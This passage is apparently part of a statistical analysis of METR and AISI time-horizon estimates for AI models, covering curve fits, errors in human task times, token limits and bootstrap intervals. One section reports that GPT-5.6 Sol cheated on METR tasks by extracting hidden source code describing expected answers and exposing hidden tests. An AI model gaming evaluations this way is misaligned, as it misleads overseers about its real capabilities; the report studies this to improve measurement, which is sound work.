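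The corrected fit still has a related weakness. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but real AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. These failures have a large effect on the fit because the sum uses the logarithm of the predicted probability. Failing a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds a penalty of 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a task with a predicted rate of 50%. A shallower curve reduces the penalty for failures on easy tasks by predicting more of them.

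Barry tested the effect by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, because the fitted curve could now be steeper. Tasks longer than the horizon would normally constrain the other end of the curve, but the set contains none above 30 hours.

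He then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One gives all AI models a common slope. Another caps the chance of success at 99.5%, so that even trivial tasks carry some risk of failure. Others replace the logistic function with one that approaches 100% more slowly, or minimize squared errors, which reduces the effect of a single surprising failure. A few smooth the observed success rates without using a formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. Most gave a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% horizon than METR's method. Other AI models' horizons were generally less sensitive to the choice of method, because more of the tasks lay beyond them.

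Barry compared the methods by how well each predicted results it had not used. For each AI model, he left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. He left out whole families because results on similar tasks in the same family would have made the missing ones easier to predict. The common slope predicted best, by both squared error and likelihood, but several other methods, including METR's own, predicted nearly as well.

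METR's results therefore contain too little information to reliably estimate a separate slope for each AI model. Barry's published adjustments imply that using a common slope puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below METR's figure.

### The influence of a few tasks

Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 have public descriptions and solutions. An AI model that had seen these in training might do better on those tasks than on new ones, so Barry repeated the fit with private tasks only. Most AI models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

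Nearly all of this drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks in machine-learning research that METR rates at eight hours each. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. Claude Opus 4.6 is also good at other tasks of this type, where the goal is the best possible score rather than a single correct answer. Barry concluded that its successes were probably genuine and that the drop showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

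Scores also changed when METR updated its task set. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The estimate for GPT-4 1106, a version from November 2023, fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, below its earlier 95% interval. Most other new estimates stayed within the earlier intervals. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the old and new scores measure slightly different things.

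### Errors in the human times

The fit treats the time a human needs for each task as exact. However, METR often has only a few successful human attempts at a task. Sometimes it has none, and someone estimates the time instead. These estimates make up 29% of the times in the set and are most common for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have a measured human time.

Barry estimated the size of the errors from tasks that several people had completed and from tasks with both an estimated and a measured time. By his calculation, about 80% of times from individual human attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimated times were within a factor of four.

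Random errors of this size bias time horizons instead of cancelling out. Many of the longest recorded task times are probably too high, just as some of the top scorers in an exam probably had a lucky day. If an AI model passes a task that METR rates at 20 hours but that really takes 10, it gets credit for a harder task than it completed. This raises the 50% horizons of the strongest AI models. Random errors also mix hard tasks in with easy ones at each recorded length, which makes the fitted curve shallower and lowers 80% horizons.

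Barry first tried a simple correction by capping every task at eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10 to 15%. He then used simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, a method that estimates the effect of existing noise by adding more:

1. Multiply each human time by a random error whose variance is $\lambda$ times that of the error already in the data. Barry made 200 such datasets for each value of $\lambda$.
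2. Fit the horizon in every dataset and describe how it changes with $\lambda$. Barry used the curve $H(\lambda)=H_{\text{obs}}\,e^{b\lambda}$, where $H_{\text{obs}}$ is the horizon from the unaltered data.
3. Extend the curve back to $\lambda=-1$, which represents data without any error. The corrected horizon is $H_{\text{obs}}\,e^{-b}$.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction brings METR's 50% horizon down by 36% and brings different methods closer together:

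| Method | 50% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Common slope | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull curve | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min | 1 h 14 min |

The Weibull curve comes from statistics on survival times, and here failure at a task takes the place of death. With METR's own curve, the same AI model has a 50% horizon of either 12 hours or 5 hours 20 minutes, depending on whether the analyst includes public tasks and corrects for errors in the human task times.

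The correction is very uncertain because it extends a curve into a region where nobody can collect data. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 rose by between 0 and 150% in the middle 95% of simulations. He thinks correcting errors in the human times might lower the horizons of the best AI models by about 30%, but he can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. The correction had little effect on the 50% horizons of AI models before Claude Opus 4.5.

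Other biases could have the opposite effect. METR counts only successful human attempts, and people fail more than half of their attempts at many of the longer tasks. Some of those who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished, so, as Kwa and colleagues point out, the recorded times for long tasks may be too short. METR also uses the geometric mean of the human times, and the ordinary mean would be about 25% higher.

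SIMEX deals only with random error around a typical completion time, so it doesn't determine whose time should count. In a small experiment on five issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

### When longer does not mean harder

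Even perfectly measured human times may not be a good scale of difficulty. Under METR's curve, each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from 2 to 4 minutes or from 2 to 4 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with two statistical models.

They first replaced the straight line in METR's fit with a flexible one. For AI model $j$, the logarithm of the odds of success becomes

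$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the AI model's ability and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. The function $f$ is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and it can rise or stay level but never fall. All 26 AI models share the same $f$ and the same $\beta$. Barry had tried a separate spline for each AI model without beating the common slope. Nguyen and Fithian suspect that sharing made the difference, since it lets every AI model's results help to determine the shape.

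Nguyen and Fithian's other statistical model uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The method infers a question's difficulty from which test-takers, strong or weak, answer it correctly. Nguyen and Fithian estimate each task's difficulty from the results of all the AI models. That difficulty is the sum of a value predicted from how long the task takes humans, a deviation shared by the task family, and a deviation for the task itself. The fit also allows for correlation between runs. They calculate the chance of success at a given human time by averaging over the distribution of difficulty among tasks of that length.

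In both fits, tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take about 2 minutes. An AI model that can do a 4-minute task can usually do a 15-minute one too. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people doing 5- to 15-minute tasks and found that these people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may be part of the reason difficulty rises so little.

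Nguyen and Fithian tested the two fits on new data by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Two of their four scores measure errors in the predicted chance of success at every task length, and the other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The score for the 80% horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer task. A horizon that is too long therefore receives large penalties for failures on tasks below it, while one that is too short receives many small penalties for successes on tasks above it.

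They calculated each score with three ways of weighting tasks and families, which gave twelve comparisons. Both of their fits beat the common-slope logistic curve in all twelve. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. Some of the new 50% horizons for these models lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the latest horizons change less. For most individual AI models, the results are too noisy to show a clear difference between the fits.

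Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons track the abilities in their item-response fit almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$ on a logarithmic scale), and more closely than that fit's own time horizons do. METR's straight-line curve may measure ability well but convert it into hours slightly inaccurately. The conversion matters for a threshold such as one month of human work, because nobody has measured how difficulty rises with human time beyond 30 hours. Another flat or steep stretch there would change how much ability a one-month horizon represents.

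### Disagreement over 80% horizons

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an 80% horizon can mean two things. It can be the length at which an AI model passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it passes 80% of runs across all tasks of that length, easy and hard. Jonas Moss calls these the typical and the marginal horizon in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026).

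The typical and marginal horizons agree at 50% success but differ at 80%, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or odds of 4 to 1. Half the tasks of that length are easier, which multiplies the odds by eight and gives a 97% chance. The other half are harder, which divides the odds by eight and gives a 33% chance. The average over all tasks is only 65%, because success can't rise above 100% and so the gain on easier tasks is smaller than the loss on harder ones. If the AI model starts from a 50% chance instead, the two halves give 89% and 11%, which average to 50%.

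Moss fitted an item-response model to METR's data with a random deviation in difficulty for each task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he got a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. For the best AI models in his data, the marginal horizon was only around 6 minutes. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the useful one because someone who gives an AI model a task doesn't know in advance whether it is hard for its length. He also argued that METR overstates the marginal horizon by roughly a factor of ten.

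In the comments on the post, a METR researcher replied that METR's figure is closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to all tasks at each length, including unusually hard ones, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. Moss agreed that he had been wrong to call METR's figure a typical horizon, but he still doubted that it was a true marginal one, because METR never averages over a fitted distribution of difficulty.

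By contrast, a Bayesian analysis by a statistician who works with METR gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, though it also used the marginal definition. He suggested that his analysis and Moss's differ in how they treat tasks without a measured human time. Moss included those tasks when he estimated how much difficulty varies. Errors in their estimated times look like variation in difficulty, which makes hard tasks seem more common and shortens the marginal horizon. The statistician calculated his horizons only for tasks with measured times. He had posted just a quick plot, so readers could not check his result in detail.

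METR's curve already accounts for the variation that Moss thought it ignored, so his factor of ten is not a good estimate of METR's error. Barry's SIMEX correction also suggests that METR's 80% horizons are too low, perhaps by 20%. But the disagreement shows that the 80% horizon depends heavily on how much of the scatter an analyst attributes to inaccurate human times. More accurate human times for long tasks would help resolve the disagreement.

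Some analysts have taken the shallow slope as evidence that an AI model becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve alone can't show this. Any logistic curve with $\beta\le 1$, meaning an 80% horizon at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, could also arise if the risk of failure were constant within each task but higher on some tasks than on others.

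### Token budgets

An AI model's score also depends on how much text evaluators let it read and write. Evaluators usually stop a run after a fixed number of tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared scores on the same kinds of hacking tasks under different token limits. For the best AI models, the 80% horizon was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

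A low token limit affects long tasks most. On both AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an AI model needs rises nearly in proportion to the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. With a limit of 2.5 million, an AI model can finish most short tasks but may run out of tokens on a long one that it could have solved. The evaluators then record a failure, which lowers the fitted horizon. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no AI model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

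Newer AI models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed token limit understates progress between generations. One recent AI model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Among AI models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

The effect doesn't appear in every evaluation. On a set of health questions, every AI model that AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the models they tested stopped improving far below METR's token limits, and METR still checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. AISI's 14-hour figure depends on a small number of long tasks, so its exact value deserves less weight than the sevenfold difference between the two limits.

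The software around an AI model can also shift its score. When METR moved its evaluations to a different software platform and repeated the original tasks, the 50% horizon of o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Some of this was chance variation between runs, but METR found a statistically significant drop in the task scores of o3 and GPT-4o.

### Whether cheating counts as success

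In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public AI model it had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed the hidden tests.

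METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. An AI model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting the run as a success credits the model with solving a task it avoided. Discarding such runs left METR without any results on several of the long tasks that matter most for a horizon of this length. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, reflects how little evidence remained. Even before any runs were discarded, only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder.

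METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading AI models partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be sensible, but a forecaster can't use the judgement as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

### What the published intervals include

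METR calculates its 95% intervals by resampling task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. The intervals therefore include chance variation between runs and the uncertainty from having a limited sample of tasks. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and it often accounts for a factor of two in each direction. The intervals also include much of the effect of the RE-Bench tasks on Claude Opus 4.6's score, since some resamples contain few or none of those tasks.

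Everything else stays fixed in every redraw, so the intervals leave out errors in the human times, the choice of curve, the pass marks, the token limit, the software around the AI model and the treatment of cheating. They also left out the error from the regularization mistake, because METR's code repeated it in each refit.

Barry found that most of his alternative curves still gave horizons inside METR's intervals, which are very wide. Adding a few moderate errors would not widen them by much. Suppose an interval extends by a factor of 2 in each direction, and the choice of curve and the human times each add an independent error of up to a factor of 1.5. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares on a logarithmic scale, so the total is

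$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2+(\ln 1.5)^2+(\ln 1.5)^2}\approx 2.5.$$

This calculation assumes that the errors are as likely to raise a horizon as to lower it. For Claude Opus 4.6, most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so the interval needs to move down as well as widen. Token limits and cheating changed horizons by factors of about 7 and more than 20, respectively, which are too large to treat as small additions. A forecaster can handle these effects only by comparing scores from tests with the same rules.

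An error that doubles every AI model's horizon moves a predicted date by only one doubling time, because the slope of the trend stays the same. Many of the errors that the intervals leave out are more troublesome because they affect some models more than others. The regularization mistake and the errors in human times raised the 50% horizons of the strongest AI models most, and low token limits hold back the newest models most. Such errors change the slope of the trend, so they shift a predicted date more when the threshold is further away.

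## Redrawing families, tasks and runs to estimate uncertainty

Ideally, evaluators would measure how uncertain a time horizon is by building hundreds of new test sets, testing the same AI model on each, and seeing how much the horizon varied. Since they have only one test set, the bootstrap treats it as a stand-in for the whole population of tasks and draws new test sets from it. METR and AISI both calculate their intervals this way because the method works for any score a computer can recalculate, including one from a fitted curve.

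### The algorithm

The bootstrap is hierarchical when it follows the grouping of the data. With three levels, it goes as follows for one AI model:

1. Draw families. From a test set with $F$ task families, pick $F$ at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks. For each family picked, draw as many tasks as the family contains, again with replacement. If a family appears twice, draw its tasks separately each time.
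3. Draw runs. For each task picked, draw as many runs as the AI model made on it, with replacement.
4. Refit. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve to the redrawn results and record the horizon.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 thousands of times.
6. Sort the recorded horizons. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

A small test set might have three families: crosswords, web servers and data cleaning. One redraw might contain crosswords twice, data cleaning once and no web servers. The horizon calculated from that redraw is one the evaluators might have reported if they had happened to write more puzzles. With 80 families, a redraw leaves out about 37% of them on average.

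Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 redraws over families, tasks and runs. AISI used 1,000 and describes redrawing only tasks and runs. If AISI's tasks come in groups of similar ones, redrawing them individually makes its intervals too narrow. The number of redraws matters much less. With 1,000, chance can put the lower limit anywhere from about the 1.5th to the 3.5th percentile, and with 10,000 it stays between about the 2.2nd and the 2.8th. More redraws make the limits more exact but add no information about the AI model.

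Step 4 needs new weights because redrawing changes the make-up of the test set. An early version of METR's code kept the old weights. Kwa and colleagues tested three AI models on internal software issues, including this one, and none of the three fixed it. By March 2026, METR was recalculating the weights in every redraw.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa explains that 2.5% of the redraws produce a horizon below the lower limit because they happen to pick harder tasks. He adds that he has no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

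Companies use the same method for everyday tests. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company Indeed, recommends it for tests with several correlated runs on each input. Indeed points out that evaluators of language models can collect more data inexpensively at any time, whereas medical researchers can't have a patient develop a disease a second time. For dangerous capabilities, though, only extra runs are inexpensive, because a new eight-hour task needs a designer and, ideally, several experts who will spend a day on it.

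### What redrawing cannot reveal

Redrawing only rearranges the results in hand, so errors in the task lengths and in the shape of the curve recur in every redraw.

A reader of *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique of how people use METR's results, checked how much the intervals depend on the logistic curve. At each of many closely spaced task lengths, he estimated the success rate using only tasks of similar length. His interval consisted of the lengths at which the data could not rule out a 50% success rate. (A Wilson interval likewise consists of the success rates that the data cannot rule out.) His intervals were a bit wider than METR's, because fitting a logistic curve also uses results on much shorter and longer tasks to estimate the horizon. The extra precision this gives METR's intervals is real only if the curve is right.

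The bootstrap also can't draw a kind of task that the test set lacks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as surroundings that change while the AI model works, or mistakes that it can't undo. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. An attack on a defended network probably has many of these features too.

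### Too narrow when families are few

Even for the uncertainty that it does measure, the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few families. To see by how much, ignore tasks and runs for a moment and suppose that the score is the average of $F$ family averages $y_1,\dots,y_F$. The usual estimate of their variance, $s^2$, divides the sum of squared distances from the average by $F-1$. The bootstrap draws from the observed values themselves, and their variance divides the same sum by $F$. The bootstrap's standard error is therefore

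$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{boot}}=\sqrt{\frac{F-1}{F}}\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt F}.$$

For six families, the factor $\sqrt{5/6}$ makes the standard error 9% too small.

A larger error comes from the percentiles. When the redrawn averages roughly follow a bell curve, their middle 95% extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. But with six families the standard error is itself a rough estimate, and the t distribution, which allows for this, requires a multiplier of 2.57. Together, the two errors make the bootstrap interval $0.913\times1.96/2.57$, or about 70%, as wide as the t interval. If family averages follow a bell curve, the coverage is easy to calculate:

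| Families | Width relative to t interval | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |
| 80 | 98% | 94.5% |

The problem can matter even though METR has about 80 families, because the families don't contribute equally to the estimate of an AI model's horizon. In a logistic fit with a known slope, the information that a task provides about the horizon is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the AI model's chance of success. A task with a 50% chance of success provides about 13 times as much information as one with a 98% chance. Most of METR's tasks are easy for the strongest AI models, so these models' horizons depend mainly on the few families with long tasks. If about ten families matter, the second row of the table is a better guide than the last.

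*How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about METR's original test set. During 2025, the horizons of the best AI models lay between one and four hours, but only 14 of the tasks fell in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours but none on the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which came from hacking contests. Its fitted horizon was 59 minutes, and a different six tasks of two to four hours could easily have changed that estimate.

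Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the interval's upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, and its width on a logarithmic scale shrank by 40%. If the long tasks were independent and provided all the information, the width would have shrunk by about a third. The two figures are close enough to support the idea that long tasks determine most of the width.

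### Too wide when the same noise counts twice

Redrawing at every level also causes an error in the opposite direction. In the balanced design from the section on success rates, the average score has variance $V=\sigma_F^2/F+\sigma_T^2/(FT)+\sigma_R^2/(FTR)$.

Redrawing whole families, while keeping the tasks and runs within each one fixed, already gives an expected variance of $\frac{F-1}{F}V$, which is nearly all of $V$. A family's observed average depends on which tasks and runs were sampled, so the variation between family averages includes noise from families, tasks and runs.

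Drawing tasks within the families then adds the variation between tasks a second time, along with the run noise in each task's average. Drawing runs within tasks adds the run noise yet again. The expected variance of the full three-level bootstrap is

$$\frac{F-1}{F}\,V+\frac{T-1}{T}\left(\frac{\sigma_T^2}{FT}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{FTR}\right)+\frac{R-1}{R}\cdot\frac{\sigma_R^2}{FTR}.$$

When $F$, $T$ and $R$ are all large, this approaches $\frac{\sigma_F^2}{F}+\frac{2\sigma_T^2}{FT}+\frac{3\sigma_R^2}{FTR}$, so the bootstrap counts family variance once, task variance twice and run variance three times.

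The earlier invented example had 10 families, 4 tasks per family and 8 runs per task, with variances of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.08. For a success rate of 50%, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True variance, t multiplier | 9.1 | 29% to 71% |
| Redraw whole families only | 8.6 | 33% to 67% |
| Redraw families, tasks and runs | 10.0 | 30% to 70% |

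The three-level bootstrap gives an interval of almost the right width here because the double counting happens to offset the shortage of families. With 80 such families, the shortage is too small to offset much of the double counting, and the interval is 13% too wide. The interval is about 41% too wide if families don't differ, each has many tasks, and nearly all the variance comes from differences between tasks. In the worst case, it is about 73% too wide, which happens when there are many tasks and runs and nearly all the variance comes from run noise. If each family has only one task, step 2 always draws that task, so task variance is counted only once.

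METR's task families contain between 1 and 20 tasks, about three on average. The published intervals are probably slightly too wide for AI models whose horizons depend on many families. For the strongest models, the shortage of families with long tasks probably more than offsets this and makes the intervals too narrow. Drawing whole families and widening the resulting intervals with a t multiplier would remove most of both errors.

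### At the edge of the test set

An AI model that passes nearly everything creates a problem that no multiplier can fix. To locate a 50% horizon, evaluators need tasks that the AI model often fails. Suppose that all of its failures on long tasks come from $k$ of the $F$ families. A redraw leaves out all $k$ with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{F}\right)^F\approx e^{-k}.$$

With 80 families, the chance that a redraw leaves out every family with a failure on a long task is 37% if there is one such family, 13% if there are two, 5% if there are three and 1.7% if there are four. The upper limit of the interval is the 97.5th percentile. If the failures come from three families or fewer, more than 2.5% of redraws contain no failure on a long task, and the upper limit comes from one of those redraws. Such a redraw has almost no data to bring the fitted curve down to 50%, so the curve may cross 50%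 at several days or several years, or never. This is probably why the upper limit for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11,400 hours after METR had discarded the runs with cheating.

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When it added the model to its public chart in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The lower limit of the interval is more trustworthy than the upper. METR has tasks both shorter and longer than 8.5 hours, so results constrain the lower limit directly. It has no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit depends on how the logistic curve continues beyond the data. Forecasters can reasonably treat the result as evidence that the horizon was above 8.5 hours, but not that it was below 55.

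AISI ran into the same limit with its hacking tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview passed all of its runs on the six tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 passed all of its runs on five of them, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. More than a third of redraws leave out that sixth task, so they contain no failures on long tasks for GPT-5.5. For Claude Mythos Preview, no redraw contains any. AISI attributes both models' large upper error bars to these near-perfect results. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

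A perfect record on six tasks also leaves the true success rate uncertain. An AI model with a 61% chance of mastering each new task of this kind would still master all six 5% of the time. AISI reports 80% horizons, so the record doesn't by itself rule out an 80% horizon below eight hours. Redrawing the six tasks can't show this uncertainty, because every redraw is also perfect. It has to come from the results on shorter tasks, through their effect on the curve.

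### Errors that AI models share

Because all AI models attempt the same tasks, their horizons tend to be too high or too low together. Kwa and colleagues found that the success rates of pairs of models on individual tasks had an average correlation of about 0.7. Much of that correlation arises because all models do worse on long tasks. When the researchers adjusted for task length and each model's ability, the average correlation was still 0.38.

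Shared errors partly cancel in comparisons. Suppose that two AI models' horizons each have an interval that extends by a factor of 2 in either direction, and that their errors on a logarithmic scale have correlation $\rho$. The uncertainty in the ratio of the two horizons is then a factor of

$$2^{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

in either direction. This is 2.7 if the errors are independent, 2 if $\rho$ is one half, and 1.55 if $\rho$ is 0.8. A comparison is therefore more precise than a single horizon only when the correlation exceeds one half. METR's note on limitations calls the error bars for comparisons "a bit smaller", which would fit a correlation somewhat above that.

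Pairing results on the same tasks also helped METR compare its old and new software. With the new software, o3's horizon fell but stayed well inside the old interval of 49 to 171 minutes, which allows for variation in which families and tasks are drawn. A test that paired the scores task by task still detected a difference.

The slope of a trend depends on differences between AI models, so a shared error has no effect on it. Suppose that the error of each AI model's log horizon has variance $s^2$, of which a share $\rho$ is common to all of them. The common part raises or lowers the whole trend line without tilting it. If $x_i$ is the release date of AI model $i$ and there are $n$ AI models, measurement error contributes

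$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{slope})=\frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{average level})=\rho s^2+\frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{n}.$$

Adding more AI models reduces the second term in the variance of the level but not the first, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any particular AI model.

Their argument is strongest for AI models of similar ability. GPT-4's horizon depends on tasks that take people a few minutes, and GPT-5's on tasks that take hours, so an error in one group need not occur in the other. METR's new task set, for example, lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper.

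To include shared errors in an interval for the slope, the bootstrap has to draw one set of tasks, refit every AI model to that same set, fit the trend, and repeat. METR's documents leave some doubt about whether it does this. The 2025 paper describes a three-level bootstrap and relies on the correlation between AI models' errors. The March 2026 note describes redrawing the data independently for each AI model. For the interval around a single AI model, the two procedures give the same answer, and the note is mainly about such intervals. For a trend they give different answers:

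| Quantity (12 AI models, $\rho=0.5$, factor-of-2 intervals) | Same tasks for all AI models | Separate tasks for each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the slope | correct | 41% too large |
| 95% range for the average level of the trend | factor of 1.67 | factor of 1.22 |

Separate draws would make the pace of progress look less certain than it is and the level of ability look much more certain than it is. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so a forecaster who needs an interval for a trend can run the version with shared draws. Combining the published intervals of individual AI models as if they were independent would reproduce the errors in the right-hand column.

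Critics have also complained that METR's intervals are too wide to rank AI models. For instance, the intervals for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, overlap substantially, although users had no doubt which was better. A METR researcher replied that the intervals are wide mainly because of uncertainty about the tasks, which all the models share, so differences between models are generally significant. He thought METR needed a better way to present the uncertainty.

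Whether the reply holds depends on which AI models one compares. METR's newer estimates are 121 minutes for o3 (74 to 201), 214 for GPT-5 (117 to 480) and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 (170 to 729). If the errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the difference between o3 and GPT-5 is significant only if their errors have a correlation above 0.60. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the correlation would have to exceed 0.84. The average correlation of 0.38 between results on individual tasks includes run noise and pairs of very different AI models, so it can't be compared directly with these thresholds, but it gives no reason to assume a correlation as high as 0.84. METR could settle the question by publishing intervals for the ratios of horizons, calculated by using the same redraws for each AI model.

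### Corrections for few families

The simplest correction is to widen the bootstrap interval. For ten families, the table of widths implies multiplying the interval's width on a logarithmic scale by $1/0.82$, or about 1.2. The analyst has to judge how many families really determine the horizon, and a wrong guess makes the interval too narrow or too wide.

Economists face a similar problem when they study a policy that only a few states have adopted. In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (2008), Cameron, Gelbach and Miller examined several remedies for data with roughly five to thirty clusters. In their simulations, standard tests that should have rejected a true value 5% of the time rejected it about 10% of the time, and their best methods brought the rate down to about 5%. The best known is the wild cluster bootstrap, which tests one candidate value at a time:

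1. Fit the regression with the quantity of interest fixed at the candidate value, and record each observation's residual, its distance from the fitted value.
2. Toss a coin for each cluster. On tails, reverse the sign of every residual in that cluster.
3. Add the residuals back to the fitted values, refit the regression without fixing anything, and divide the estimate's distance from the candidate by its clustered standard error.
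4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Reject the candidate if the same ratio in the real data is more extreme than 95% of the simulated ones.

The interval consists of the candidates that the test does not reject. Every simulated dataset includes every cluster, so none loses all the long tasks. The method compares ratios whose standard errors also vary between datasets, so it needs no separate t multiplier. But six clusters allow only 64 combinations of coin tosses, which makes the results coarse.

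The method works better for average success rates and linear trends than for METR's curve. If the curve predicts a 90% success rate on a task and the AI model fails every run, the residual is −0.9, and reversing its sign gives an impossible success rate of 180%. Statisticians have developed versions for such curves that perturb each cluster's influence on the fit instead of its results. However, if an AI model had no failures on long tasks, its time horizon would still have no clear upper limit.

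Bias-corrected intervals address a different fault. They help when the redrawn horizons are off-centre from the original estimate. Let $z_0$ be the point on the standard bell curve below which lies the same share of probability as the share of redraws below the original estimate. If $\Phi$ is the bell curve's cumulative probability, the corrected limits are the percentiles

$$\Phi(2z_0-1.96)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(2z_0+1.96).$$

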